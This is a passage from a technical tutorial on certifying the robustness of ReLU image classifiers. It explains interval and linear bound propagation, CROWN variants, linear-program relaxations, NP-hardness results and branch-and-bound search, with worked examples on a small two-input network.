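Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen show that a linear function has the same minimum over this set as over its convex hull, so a verifier that uses linear bounds on a deep network has to certify the whole hull. The hull includes images with many slightly changed pixels, which the attacker can't produce. In their tests with k = 1, this method certified 94 of 97 robust images on one MNIST network and none of 94 on another. On three networks for Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), it certified none of the 219 images that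 an exact verifier found robust.

They also found that the limits on pixel values matter. The hull is the part of a stretched 1-norm ball that lies within those limits. With many pixels, dropping the limits adds almost nothing to the volume, but it lets the attacker use the whole budget on one pixel. In the small example with k = 2, dropping them would lower the minimum from 0 to −0.25.

Exact verifiers therefore divide the problem into cases. A 28 by 28 image has about 2.4 trillion sets of five pixels, too many to check separately. *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (2024) uses larger sets, chosen so that every set of k pixels lies inside at least one of them. If the network is robust when all the pixels in each larger set vary freely, no k-pixel attack can succeed.

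Deng, He and colleagues (2026) divide the problem more flexibly with their verifier, FocusBranch. Each case consists of a set S of pixels and a number l, and covers the attacks that change at most k − l pixels outside S. The minimum of a linear function over a case again has a closed form. If the resulting bound on the margin is positive, the case is verified. If not, FocusBranch splits S into smaller overlapping sets or, once S has only l pixels, adds a pixel to S and raises l by one. When S has k pixels and the bound is still not positive, a mixed-integer solver decides the case exactly.

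With k = 5 and a half-hour limit per image, FocusBranch certified 641 of 740 images with no known attack, while the strongest earlier verifier certified 375. Some of this gain comes from processing many cases at once, which the earlier verifier can't do. Deng and colleagues name this as the benefit for convolutional networks. Success falls quickly as k grows. On one Fashion-MNIST network, FocusBranch certified all 68 candidate images at k = 3 but only 4 of 47 at k = 6.

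## How can the minimum be bounded from below without being found?

At a radius of 0.25, both ReLUs of the small network stayed active around (1, 0.5), so its margins were linear and the dual norm formula gave their exact minima. At the original radius of 0.5, x1 − x2 can be negative, which switches the second ReLU off. The margins are then no longer linear across the whole square, so the formula doesn't apply directly. In a large network, thousands of ReLUs can switch like this.

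A verifier can bound the minimum from below by replacing the network with a simpler approximation that allows every output the network can produce over the input ball, and some that it can't. The usual replacements are intervals, linear functions and linear programs. Each gives a number no higher than the true minimum, so a positive number certifies that the network is robust over that ball.

### Interval propagation

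Interval propagation computes a lower and an upper limit for every number in the network, layer by layer from the input to the output. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, store the intervals entering an affine layer as a vector of centres μ and a vector of radii r. If the layer has weights W and constants b, the intervals leaving it have

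centres Wμ + b and radii |W|r,

where |W| is W with every minus sign removed. The absolute values cover the worst case, in which each incoming number sits at whichever end of its interval moves the result furthest. A ReLU never decreases as its input rises, so the verifier simply applies it to both ends of the interval.

In the small network, both inputs have radius 0.5. The sum x1 + x2 has centre 1.5 and radius 1, so it lies in [0.5, 2.5]. The difference x1 − x2 has centre 0.5 and radius 1, so it lies in [−0.5, 1.5]. After the ReLUs, h1 lies in [0.5, 2.5] and h2 in [0, 1.5]. Interval propagation therefore gives lower bounds of −0.25 for B, −0.8 for C and 1.7 for D, the same as the crude calculation earlier.

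The method takes only about as much computation as running the network twice. Its bound is loose because, as in the crude calculation, the method can combine values of h1 and h2 that no single input produces. As x moves through the square, the pair (x1 + x2, x1 − x2) covers a square standing on one corner, and the intervals enclose it in an upright square with twice the area. In a deep network this enclosure is repeated at every layer, so the excess usually grows with depth.

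Interval bounds are often useless on an ordinarily trained network, but a network can be trained to make them tighter. Gowal and colleagues trained networks on a loss computed from interval bounds, starting with a radius of zero and raising it slowly. On MNIST at radius 0.3, 8.05% of test images were misclassified or uncertified, compared with 19.32% in the best earlier result for a single network. They used a complete verifier for the final count, so 8.05% measures the trained network's robustness rather than the tightness of its interval bounds.

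### Merging c into the last layer

The interval calculation for C started from h1 − h2 + 0.2, the formula left after subtracting C's weights from A's. This gives a tighter lower bound than computing an interval for each logit and then subtracting. A's logit, h1 + h2, is at least 0.5 and C's logit, 2·h2 − 0.2, is at most 2.8, so separate intervals give a bound of −2.3 instead of −0.8. For B the bound drops from −0.25 to 0.5 − 2.25 = −1.75, and for D it drops from 1.7 to 0.2.

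Bounding the two logits separately gives a looser result because they share h2. A's lower limit assumes that h2 is 0, while C's upper limit assumes that it is 1.5, and no input makes both true. Subtracting the logits' weights first leaves a single h2 term, with coefficient −1, so the bound uses only one value of h2. Gowal and colleagues call this step eliding the last layer and prove that it never makes the bound looser. It requires one subtraction of weights per target.

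Merging also helps tighter methods. A verifier that bounds each logit separately with the linear functions described next gets −1.25 for B and −1.8 for C, which is worse than merged intervals. Zhang and colleagues define CROWN's certified radius by comparing separately bounded logits, and mention in a footnote that replacing the last layer's weights with their difference improves the result.

### Linear bound propagation

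Linear bound propagation avoids much of the looseness of intervals by bounding the margin with a linear function of the input. Because this bound is written in terms of x1 and x2, it accounts for the fact that h1 and h2 rise and fall together, which is lost when each has its own interval.

The only obstacle is the unstable ReLUs. Suppose a ReLU's input z has pre-activation bounds l and u, with l below zero and u above it. Between l and u, the graph of max(0, z) lies on or below the straight line that joins its two ends, and on or above any line through the origin with a slope α between 0 and 1:

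αz ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

For h2, where l = −0.5 and u = 1.5, the upper line is 0.75·(x1 − x2 + 0.5). A stable ReLU needs no approximation, because throughout the ball it equals z if l ≥ 0 and 0 if u ≤ 0.

To obtain a lower bound on the margin, the verifier works backwards from the output.

1. It merges c into the last layer, which expresses the margin as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs plus a constant.
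2. It replaces each unstable ReLU by a line. If the ReLU's coefficient in the sum is positive, a smaller output lowers the margin, so the verifier uses the lower line. If the coefficient is negative, it uses the upper line.
3. It substitutes the affine formula for each ReLU's input, which turns the sum into one over the outputs of the layer before.
4. It repeats the last two steps until only the network's inputs remain, then minimises the resulting linear function over the ball with the dual norm formula.

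In the margin over B, h1 − 0.5·h2, the first ReLU is stable and the second has a negative coefficient, so its upper line applies:

(x1 + x2) − 0.5·0.75·(x1 − x2 + 0.5) = 0.625·x1 + 1.375·x2 − 0.1875.

This function is 1.125 at the centre of the square. Its weights add up to 2, so it can fall by at most 0.5·2 = 1 within the square, which gives a lower bound of 0.125. This bound is positive, so it rules out B, which the interval bound of −0.25 could not do.

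For C the function is

(x1 + x2) − 0.75·(x1 − x2 + 0.5) + 0.2 = 0.25·x1 + 1.75·x2 − 0.175.

The new linear lower bound on the margin over C is 0.95 at the centre and can again fall by 1, so its minimum is −0.05. This is 0.75 higher than before but still just below zero, so it doesn't certify the input. The minimum occurs at (0.5, 0), where the network's actual margin over C is 0.2. The two values differ because the upper line puts h2 at 0.75 there, whereas the ReLU outputs 0.5. The margin over D doesn't contain h2, so its bound remains 1.7.

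The same backward pass works for other norms, with a different final step. In the 2-norm ball of radius 0.5, x1 − x2 stays between about −0.207 and 1.207, so the upper line changes slightly. The lower bounds are then about 0.43 for B, 0.17 for C and 1.99 for D, so linear bounds certify the disc, although they can't certify the square around it.

### Fast-Lin and CROWN

The upper line is the tightest possible, but the slope of the lower line is a free choice, and early methods choose it differently. *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (Weng, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) introduced Fast-Lin, which gives the lower line the same slope as the upper one, u/(u − l). CROWN uses slope 1 if u is at least |l| and slope 0 otherwise, which minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU.

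On small networks, Weng and colleagues' methods, Fast-Lin and Fast-Lip, certified radii two to three times smaller than the exact ones found by Reluplex, but took less than a ten-thousandth of the time. On larger networks, their radii were usually within about 10% of those from linear programming, and they ran 33 to 14,000 times faster. Zhang and colleagues later found that CROWN's average certified radii were larger than Fast-Lin's, by 19% to 21% on a four-layer MNIST network and by 26% on a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, though CROWN took roughly twice as long to compute them.

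CROWN handles smooth activations such as tanh and the sigmoid as well as ReLUs. It bounds the smooth ones using tangents and lines through the ends of the curve, and Zhang and colleagues put the extra computing time at about 20%.

A linear bound is occasionally looser than an interval bound. For example, to bound h2 alone from below, CROWN would choose slope 1, because 1.5 exceeds 0.5, and use x1 − x2, whose minimum is −0.5. Interval propagation gives 0, which is exact. Tang (2022), in *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods*, therefore computes both kinds of pre-activation bounds and keeps the higher of the two lower limits and the lower of the two upper limits. Both kinds are valid, so this choice can't invalidate a certificate.

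### Pre-activation bounds in deeper layers

The lines depend on l and u, so a verifier needs these pre-activation bounds for every ReLU before it can bound the margin. In the first hidden layer, each ReLU's input is linear in the network's input, and the dual norm formula gives its exact limits. In deeper layers, the verifier treats each ReLU's input as the network's output and bounds it the same way. *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* (2026) describes this recursion, which bounds each value once from above and once from below. The verifier has to finish each layer before starting the next, because the lines in one layer affect the bounds in all later ones.

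If the small network had a second hidden layer containing a ReLU with input h1 − h2, that input would be 2·x2 where x1 is at least x2, and x1 + x2 elsewhere. It would never be negative on the square, so the ReLU would be stable. Interval propagation, however, would give limits of −1 and 2.5 for the input, and the backward pass would give −0.25 and 2. Both methods would therefore treat the ReLU as unstable, but with very different lines. When the input is zero, the upper line exceeds the ReLU's true output by −lu/(u − l), which is about 0.71 for the interval limits and 0.22 for the backward-pass limits. This error carries over to any margin that includes the ReLU.

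Wong and Kolter warn that loose pre-activation bounds give the attacker too much freedom. The relaxed network can then have activations in later layers that no input produces, and the lowest margin may occur at one of these.

A single backward pass takes about as long as a standard gradient calculation, according to *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on a current verifier. Most of the computation goes into the pre-activation bounds, because every neuron needs its own pass. For a network with m layers of n neurons each, Zhang and colleagues give CROWN's running time as proportional to m²n³. Interval propagation needs roughly mn² operations.

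Memory can limit verification before running time does. *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2021) found that CROWN used more than 12 GB of memory to verify one CIFAR-10 image on a small four-layer convolutional network. Earlier tests of CROWN had used fully connected networks with at most several thousand neurons per layer.

A common compromise uses interval propagation for all the pre-activation bounds and a backward pass only for the output. *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (2024) calls this combination CROWN-IBP. Tang treats it as one setting in a general scheme that specifies, for each layer, how many layers to unroll backwards before using intervals. Unrolling none gives interval propagation. Unrolling every layer back to the input gives Fast-Lin or CROWN, depending on the choice of slope. CROWN-IBP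 and CROWN give the same result on the small network, because it has only one hidden layer and intervals already give exact limits on both ReLUs' inputs.

### The linear program over the triangle

Linear bound propagation picks one lower line for each ReLU, but several lower lines are valid at the same time. The linear program that Wong and Kolter use keeps both of the extreme ones, with slopes 0 and 1. If z is the input of an unstable ReLU and h is its output, the program replaces the equation h = max(0, z) with three inequalities:

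h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, and (u − l)·h ≤ u·(z − l).

These constraints describe a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). It is the smallest convex set that contains the ReLU's graph between l and u, so no convex relaxation of that one ReLU can be tighter. Wong and Kolter credit Ehlers with using the same triangle in 2017, as one step of a complete verifier.

The verifier minimises the margin over all inputs in the ball and all values of h that satisfy the triangle's inequalities, with the affine layers kept exact. For the infinity norm, every constraint is linear, so this is a linear program. Its minimum is at least as high as the bound from a single backward pass with the same pre-activation bounds, because every lower line the pass could use follows from those inequalities.

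For C, the program minimises (x1 + x2) − h2 + 0.2 subject to

h2 ≥ 0, h2 ≥ x1 − x2, and h2 ≤ 0.75·(x1 − x2 + 0.5).

A larger h2 lowers the margin, so h2 always lies on the upper line at the program's minimum. The backward pass used the same line, and the answer is again −0.05. The two inequalities that limit h2 from below have no effect. The same is true for B, while the margin for D does not depend on h2.

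| Method | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals for each logit separately | −1.75 | −2.3 | 0.2 |
| Intervals after merging c | −0.25 | −0.8 | 1.7 |
| Linear bounds after merging c | 0.125 | −0.05 | 1.7 |
| Linear program | 0.125 | −0.05 | 1.7 |

The triangle helps when an unstable ReLU has a positive coefficient. Suppose for a moment that the network had a fifth class, E, with logit 1.5·h1 − 1.1. The margin of A over E would be h2 − 0.5·h1 + 1.1, which is 0.85 at the centre. A backward pass now has to choose a slope for h2's lower line, and the bound on the margin becomes the minimum of

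(α − 0.5)·x1 − (α + 0.5)·x2 + 1.1.

| Slope α | Linear function | Minimum on the square |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5·x1 − 0.5·x2 + 1.1 | −0.15 |
| 0.5 | −x2 + 1.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.75 (Fast-Lin) | 0.25·x1 − 1.25·x2 + 1.1 | −0.025 |
| 1 (CROWN) | 0.5·x1 − 1.5·x2 + 1.1 | −0.15 |

Fast-Lin and CROWN would both fail to rule out E. The linear program uses h2 ≥ 0 and h2 ≥ x1 − x2 together and returns a lower bound of 0.1 on the margin, which rules out E. This bound equals the exact minimum, because the margin over E is 0.1 at (1, 1).

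To compute this lower bound, a verifier has to solve a separate optimisation program for each target class of each input, and each program has a variable for every activation in the network. Wong and Kolter considered this impractical with standard solvers. To get the tightest pre-activation bounds as well, a verifier would have to solve two more programs for every neuron.

### Wong and Kolter's dual

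Every linear program that minimises one quantity has a dual program that maximises another. Any allowed solution of the dual, optimal or not, has a value no higher than the minimum of the original program. A verifier that only needs a lower bound can therefore compute the value of any allowed dual solution, without solving either program.

Wong and Kolter showed that the dual of their program has a very convenient form. Its free variables are one number α between 0 and 1 for each unstable ReLU. Once these are fixed, a single backward pass through a slightly modified network computes everything else. The pass starts from −c and multiplies by the transposed weights of each layer in turn. At each ReLU it does one of three things:

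- it sets the value to zero if the ReLU is always off
- it leaves the value unchanged if the ReLU is always on
- it multiplies the value by u/(u − l) or by α, depending on its sign, if the ReLU is unstable

For C in the small network, merging c gives the two hidden units coefficients of 1 and −1, so their values in the dual's pass are −1 and 1. The first ReLU is always on and leaves −1 unchanged, while the second multiplies 1 by 0.75. Multiplying the results by the transposed first-layer weights gives the vector (−0.25, −1.75), the negative of the weights in the linear bound for C. Wong and Kolter's formula adds up the constants and subtracts ε times the 1-norm of this vector, which gives −0.05.

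Salman and colleagues explained this agreement by deriving the same backward pass from both the linear program and its dual. The number α in the dual is the slope of the ReLU's lower line. Setting it to u/(u − l), as Wong and Kolter did in their experiments, gives Fast-Lin, and choosing it by CROWN's rule gives CROWN. All three methods are therefore quick, approximate ways of solving the same linear program. With the best slopes, the backward pass reaches the program's exact minimum, as it does in the example of class E at α = 0.5.

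Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks*, started from the exact network and replaced the equations that connect its layers with penalties, each weighted by a number called a multiplier. This splits the problem into smaller ones, one for each neuron, that have simple solutions. Any multipliers give a valid bound, so a user can stop the search for better ones at any time and keep the best bound found so far. The search is an unconstrained convex problem, whereas optimising over the slopes in Wong and Kolter's form is not convex in general. For ReLU networks, Dvijotham and colleagues proved that the best multipliers give the same bound as Ehlers's linear program.

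### Optimising the slopes

Current verifiers usually search for good slopes instead of fixing them by a rule. This method is usually called α-CROWN, and *Beta-CROWN* (2021) credits the idea to earlier work by Xu and colleagues. α-CROWN treats every slope α as a trainable parameter and adjusts them all by gradient ascent to raise the lower bound. After each step, it moves any slope outside the range from 0 to 1 back to the nearest end. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (2026) starts from CROWN's slopes and optimises separately for lower and upper bounds, since the best slopes for each may differ.

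The search for class E starts from CROWN's slope, α = 1, and takes two steps. At that slope, the linear function is lowest at (0.5, 1), where x1 − x2 = −0.5. Raising α adds a multiple of x1 − x2 to the function, so the bound changes at a rate of −0.5 per unit of α, and lowering α raises the bound. With a step size of 0.5, α falls to 0.75 and then to 0.5, and the bound rises from −0.15 to −0.025 and then to 0.1. If α fell further, the lowest point would jump to (1.5, 1), where x1 − x2 = 0.5, and the next gradient step would raise α again.

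This example also shows why a rule applied to one ReLU at a time can't always give the best slope. CROWN's slope of 1 leaves the smallest area between the line and the ReLU, but for this margin it gives a worse bound than a slope of 0.5. *Shifting-based Optimizable Linear Relaxations for General Activation Functions* makes the same point about lines that are optimal only locally.

Every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid lower line, so a search that ends early or gets stuck still returns a sound bound. The search adds time because every gradient step requires a full backward pass, according to *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026). These passes run well on graphics processors, which linear programming solvers have trouble using, and *Beta-CROWN* notes that CROWN can be orders of magnitude faster than such a solver. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes the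 bounds from optimised slopes as competitive with those from linear programs.

For C in the small network, optimising the slope changes nothing. The bound depends only on the upper line, which has no free parameter.

α-CROWN has a further weakness when the ball isn't a box. Chiu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Affine-Image Propagation for Tight and Scalable Neural Network Verification*, separate two sources of looseness in each layer. One is the choice of lines, and the other is the set on which the lines have to be valid. If the ReLUs' inputs could take every combination of values within their bounds, optimised slopes would lose nothing at that layer. For a 2-norm ball they can't. The corners of the box around an n-dimensional ball are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, and α-CROWN's lines have to hold at those corners too.

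An earlier method, SDP-CROWN, reduced this loss by requiring the lines to be valid only where the box overlaps an ellipsoid. It works well on networks whose training limits how fast their outputs can change. On other networks, the weights tilt and stretch the ellipsoid, and enclosing it in an axis-aligned one can add a lot of empty space. Chiu and colleagues keep the tilted ellipsoid and optimise the lines for it. On five MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks trained without such limits, they report certified accuracy 17% to 57.5% higher than the best earlier methods reached.

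### The convex relaxation barrier

In 2019 it was unclear whether the fast methods gave loose bounds because they solved the linear program only approximately or because the program itself was loose. Salman and colleagues studied this with a proof and a very large experiment.

Salman and colleagues considered every method that relaxes a network's activations separately and keeps the affine layers exact. They proved that the best relaxation of this kind has the same optimal value as its dual, so moving to the dual can't improve the bound. They also proved that the best bound from the multiplier approach of Dvijotham and colleagues has this value, even though that approach starts from the exact network instead of a relaxed one. They called this shared limit the convex relaxation barrier. For ReLU networks, it is the minimum of the linear program over the triangle.

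To measure how much the barrier matters, they solved the program exactly for every neuron and every target class, which took more than 22 CPU-years on a cluster with 1,000 processor nodes. They compared the results with Wong and Kolter's backward pass, with PGD and with a complete verifier limited to an hour per problem. The table shows some of their results for MNIST networks with two hidden layers of 100 neurons. Each figure bounds the share of test images that the network misclassifies at the centre or elsewhere in the ball.

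| Training and radius | Lower bound from PGD | Range from complete verifier | Upper bound from linear program | Upper bound from backward pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 0.03 | 20.37% | 20.43% to 48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| Adversarial (PGD), 0.1 | 15.86% | 16.25% to 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| Wong and Kolter's method, 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

Solving the program exactly certified about 10% more of the test images on the ordinary and adversarially trained networks, but much larger gaps remained. On the adversarially trained network, the complete verifier proved that at most 34.37% of the images were vulnerable, while the linear program left 61.59% uncertified. The network must therefore be robust around at least 27% of the test images even though the program couldn't certify them. That part of the gap is due to the relaxation, not a weak attack. On the network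 trained with Wong and Kolter's bounds, only about 3% of the images were robust but uncertified.

Salman and colleagues also compared radii. For ordinarily and adversarially trained MNIST networks, the smallest radius at which PGD found an adversarial example was 1.5 to 5 times the certified radius. The ratio was below 1.5 for MNIST networks trained with Wong and Kolter's method, and between 1.5 and 2 on CIFAR-10. These ratios are weaker evidence than the table because they come from ten images per dataset, and because PGD may have missed closer adversarial examples, which would make the relaxation look worse than it is.

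The barrier is less of a problem for developers who can choose how to train the network. Salman and colleagues point to interval propagation, which gives even looser bounds but had produced some of the best certified networks of the time, because training made the networks fit the bounds. This remedy is not available for a network that someone else has already trained.

α-CROWN came later, but it also relaxes each ReLU separately, so the same limit applies to it. Verifiers can get past the limit by relaxing several neurons together, as *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) does, by adding the cutting planes that *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) describes, or by splitting the problem into cases.

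The barrier affects the small network for class C. The network's pre-activation bounds are exact and the triangle is the tightest convex relaxation of its one unstable ReLU, but the linear program still gives a lower bound of −0.05 on the margin. No method that relaxes the ReLUs separately can certify the square against C, even though the network's actual margin is 0.2 at the input where the relaxed margin is lowest.

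## How is the exact minimum found, and why is it hard?

Relaxation left class C of the small network undecided, because the best lower bound on A's margin over C was −0.05. An exact method can settle C by treating the two phases of the second ReLU as separate cases. A ReLU is active when its input is positive and inactive when it is negative. At zero, both phases give the same output.

### One linear problem for each phase pattern

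Where x1 is at least x2, the second ReLU is active and the margin over C is

(x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) + 0.2 = 2·x2 + 0.2.

Since x2 is never negative on the square of radius 0.5, this is at least 0.2. Where x1 is at most x2, the ReLU outputs zero and the margin is x1 + x2 + 0.2, which is at least 0.7 even over the whole square. Both lower bounds are positive, which certifies the square against C.

The same two cases give an exact minimum of 0.25 for B, and the minimum for D is 1.7. All three minima are positive, so the network predicts A everywhere in the square.

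The margin of a larger network is also affine once the verifier fixes every ReLU's phase. Each unstable ReLU adds a linear inequality that keeps its input on the correct side of zero. For the infinity norm, a linear program therefore finds the minimum for each phase pattern, and the lowest of these minima is the exact minimum.

The exact minimum is hard to find because there can be so many activation patterns. A stable ReLU has only one phase on the ball, but n unstable ReLUs can have up to 2^n patterns between them. Ten unstable ReLUs give at most 1,024 patterns, and a hundred give at most about 1.3 × 10^30.

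### What the exact minimum adds to the radius

For the small network, we can write each method's lower bound on the margin over C as a function of the infinity-norm radius ε. The linear bound below applies from ε = 0.25, where the second ReLU becomes unstable.

| Method | Lower bound for C | Radius at which it reaches zero |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 1.2 − 4ε | 0.3 |
| Linear bounds | 1.45 − 3ε | about 0.483 |
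| Exact | 1.2 − 2ε | 0.6 |

With each method, the bound for class C reaches zero first, so the last column is also the limit for the whole network. Each method certifies every radius below its limit. The exact limit is the radius at which the ball first reaches the point (1, −0.1), where A and C tie.

The gap can be larger on trained networks. For 100 MNIST images, Tjeng and colleagues computed the exact infinity-norm distance to the nearest adversarial example with a chosen wrong label. The best lower bound from an incomplete verifier was, on average, less than half the exact distance.

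### Why no fast method works for every network

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Here the question is whether the ball contains an adversarial example. Running the network on a proposed example is an easy way to check it, but deciding whether one exists is as hard as any problem whose solutions are easy to check. If a verifier could always decide this in polynomial time, meaning a time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size, all of those problems would have fast algorithms. Most computer scientists believe that no such verifier exists. *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) fixed flaws in the original proof and showed that the problem stays hard even if every weight and bias is zero, one fixed positive value or one fixed negative value.

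A construction in Soltanalian (2026), *Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, shows where the hardness comes from. It starts with a logical formula with m clauses, each joining three literals (variables or their negations) with "or". The satisfiability problem is to decide whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true, and it is a standard NP-complete problem.

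Each variable becomes a network input between 0 and 1, where 1 means true. A negated variable has the value 1 minus that input. Every clause then gets four ReLUs:

- three that each take the value of one literal minus 1/2, with output weight 2/3
- one that takes the average of the three values minus 1/3, with output weight −1

If k of the three literals are true, the first three ReLUs add k/3 to the output. The fourth subtracts (k − 1)/3 when k is at least 1, and nothing when k is 0. A true clause therefore adds 1/3 and a false one adds nothing. Soltanalian proves that rounding fractional inputs to 0 or 1 never lowers the output, so the maximum output is m/3 if the formula is satisfiable and at most (m − 1)/3 otherwise. A verifier that could always quickly tell these two cases apart would solve satisfiability quickly.

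This network has one hidden layer and one output. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) had already proved hardness for networks this shallow.

The exact minimum is easier to find when a network has few inputs, because most phase patterns then never occur. Soltanalian tested networks with three inputs and 32 ReLUs, which in principle allow about 4.3 billion patterns. In three dimensions, each ReLU switches phase on a plane, and the largest output occurs where three of these planes or faces of the input cube meet. There are only 8,436 ways to choose the three. However, this count grows roughly as the number of ReLUs raised to the power of the number of inputs, so there are far too many combinations to check for an image with 784 pixels. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (2025) proves, under standard assumptions,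 that no algorithm can keep that exponent fixed as the number of inputs grows. It also proves that approximating a network's maximum within any multiplicative factor is NP-hard, so fast relaxations can't guarantee tight bounds on every network.

Soltanalian shows that adding a little random noise to the weights doesn't make verification easy in the worst case, so the difficulty doesn't depend on exact coincidences between weights. The proof uses formulas that are either satisfiable or have at least a tenth of their clauses false under every assignment, so the gap between the two cases grows in proportion to m. Adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0005 to every weight and bias changes the answer with probability at most e^(−m/8). A complete verifier that was fast on average over this noise for every starting network would therefore give a fast randomised algorithm for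 satisfiability.

These theorems are about the hardest networks anyone could construct. Soltanalian explicitly makes no claim that typical trained networks are hard.

Reluplex gave early evidence that practical cases can be much easier. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs, which starts from values that violate some constraints and repairs them step by step. Reluplex gives each ReLU one variable for its input and another for its output, and lets their values temporarily violate the ReLU relation before repairing them in the same way. It splits a ReLU into its two phases only when it has to. Katz and colleagues found that many ReLUs could be ignored in the search. They proved several properties of 300-ReLU prototype networks for an aircraft collision-avoidance system, when earlier dedicated tools could handle only about 10 to 20 hidden units.

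### The mixed-integer encoding

Another exact method passes the choice of phases to a general-purpose solver. A mixed-integer linear program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. For an unstable ReLU with input z, output h and pre-activation bounds l and u, Tjeng and colleagues introduce a binary variable a, which must be 0 or 1, and require

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a, and h ≤ z − l·(1 − a).

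If a = 0, then h ≤ u·a forces h to be 0, and h ≥ z allows only inputs z that are zero or negative. If a = 1, the last inequality becomes h ≤ z, so h equals z, and h ≥ 0 allows only inputs that are zero or positive. The encoding therefore reproduces the ReLU exactly, and the value of a indicates its phase.

Allowing a to take any value between 0 and 1 gives the triangle relaxation. For C, the relaxed minimum had h2 = 0.75 at (0.5, 0), which requires a = 0.5. Restricting a to 0 or 1 rules out this point.

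Any valid pre-activation bounds give the same exact minimum, but tight ones make the search much faster. Tight bounds shrink the triangle, so the solver can discard more cases early, and a ReLU that they prove stable needs no binary variable. Several earlier encodings used −M and M as the limits, where M is the larger of |l| and |u|. For h2, these limits would widen the interval from [−0.5, 1.5] to [−1.5, 1.5] and lower the relaxed bound for C from −0.05 to −0.3.

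Tjeng and colleagues measured the effect by removing one optimisation at a time. They used an MNIST network with 4,804 ReLUs, trained with Wong and Kolter's method, at radius 0.1.

| Version of the verifier | Mean time per image | Mean cases explored |
|---|---|---|
| All optimisations | 3.52 s | 1.91 |
| Linear programs for all bounds, without trying intervals first | 7.77 s | 1.91 |
| Bounds computed over all valid images, not just the ball | 57.96 s | 650 |
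| Symmetric bounds, −M and M | 4,598 s | 1,279 |

The 57.96 seconds do not include the 3,593 seconds spent once on computing bounds that the verifier could reuse for every image. The slowest version spent nearly all its time computing bounds.

On average, about 121 of this network's ReLUs were unstable, which allows up to 2.7 × 10^36 phase patterns. But the full verifier explored fewer than two cases per image on average, and none for at least half the images.

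Training affects the time as much as size does. A network with the same architecture but trained on adversarial examples had about 546 unstable ReLUs and took 136 seconds per image. A network ten times larger, trained by Wong and Kolter's method, had 312 and took 46 seconds. The number of unstable ReLUs doesn't fully determine the time either, since a network with 298 unstable ReLUs out of 500 took 312 seconds. Tjeng and colleagues also found that verification was faster when simple bounds could rule out more rival classes.

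### Branch and bound

Many current verifiers run the search themselves and use bound propagation instead of a linear programming solver. This approach, called branch and bound, keeps a list of subproblems that initially contains only the whole ball. *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (Li, Song and Li, 2026) describes the following loop.

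1. Take a subproblem from the list and compute a lower bound on the margin.
2. If the bound is positive, discard the subproblem, since it contains no adversarial example.
3. Otherwise, run the network on the input where the linear bound is lowest. If the network misclassifies it, stop and return it as an adversarial example.
4. If the network classifies it correctly, split the subproblem in two and add both parts to the list.

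An empty list means the verifier has certified the ball. For C in the small network, the first bound is −0.05, and the point that attains it, (0.5, 0), isn't an adversarial example. Splitting the second ReLU gives subproblems with positive bounds, 0.2 and 0.7, so the search ends.

Each split fixes the phase of one more ReLU, so eventually none are unstable and the subproblem is linear. The search is therefore guaranteed to end if the method used on these last subproblems finds their exact minima, but it may take exponentially many splits.

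A verifier can also split the input ball. Cutting the square at x2 = 0.5 makes the second ReLU stable in the lower half, where the bound for C is 0.2. In the upper half, tighter pre-activation bounds raise the bound for C to about 0.87. Cutting at x1 = 1 also works, but the lower of the two bounds is then only 0.03. Li and colleagues consider input splitting effective for networks with few inputs, such as those for aircraft, and intractable for images. Halving the range of every pixel of an MNIST digit once would produce 2^784 boxes.

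### Carrying the split into the bounds

Fixing a ReLU's phase also restricts which inputs belong to the subproblem. Ordinary bound propagation can't use this restriction, because it minimises the final linear function over the whole ball. *Closing the Loop* points out that a split may then fail to improve the bound.

C didn't need the restriction, but the hypothetical class E does. Its margin is h2 − 0.5·h1 + 1.1.

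| Phase of h2 | Margin over E | Minimum over the square | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inactive | −0.5·x1 − 0.5·x2 + 1.1 | −0.15 | (1.5, 1) |
| Active | 0.5·x1 − 1.5·x2 + 1.1 | −0.15 | (0.5, 1) |

Neither minimum is relevant, because h2 is active at (1.5, 1) and inactive at (0.5, 1). A verifier that ignored the restriction would still get −0.15 in both cases, the same as CROWN's bound before the split.

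β-CROWN solves this by adding the restriction to the margin with a multiplier β, which must be zero or positive. In the inactive case x1 − x2 is at most zero, so adding β·(x1 − x2) can only lower the function there, and its minimum is still a valid lower bound. The function becomes

(β − 0.5)·x1 − (β + 0.5)·x2 + 1.1.

At β = 0.5 this is 1.1 − x2, which is at least 0.1 on the square. In the active case the verifier subtracts β·(x1 − x2) instead, and β = 0.5 again gives 1.1 − x2. Both bounds therefore rise to 0.1, the exact minimum. Optimising the slope α had already reached 0.1 here without a split, but in general a verifier may need both slope optimisation and splitting.

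β-CROWN optimises the multipliers together with the slopes, and stopping early is again safe. Graphics processors can also compute the bounds for many subproblems in parallel.

### Choosing which ReLU to split

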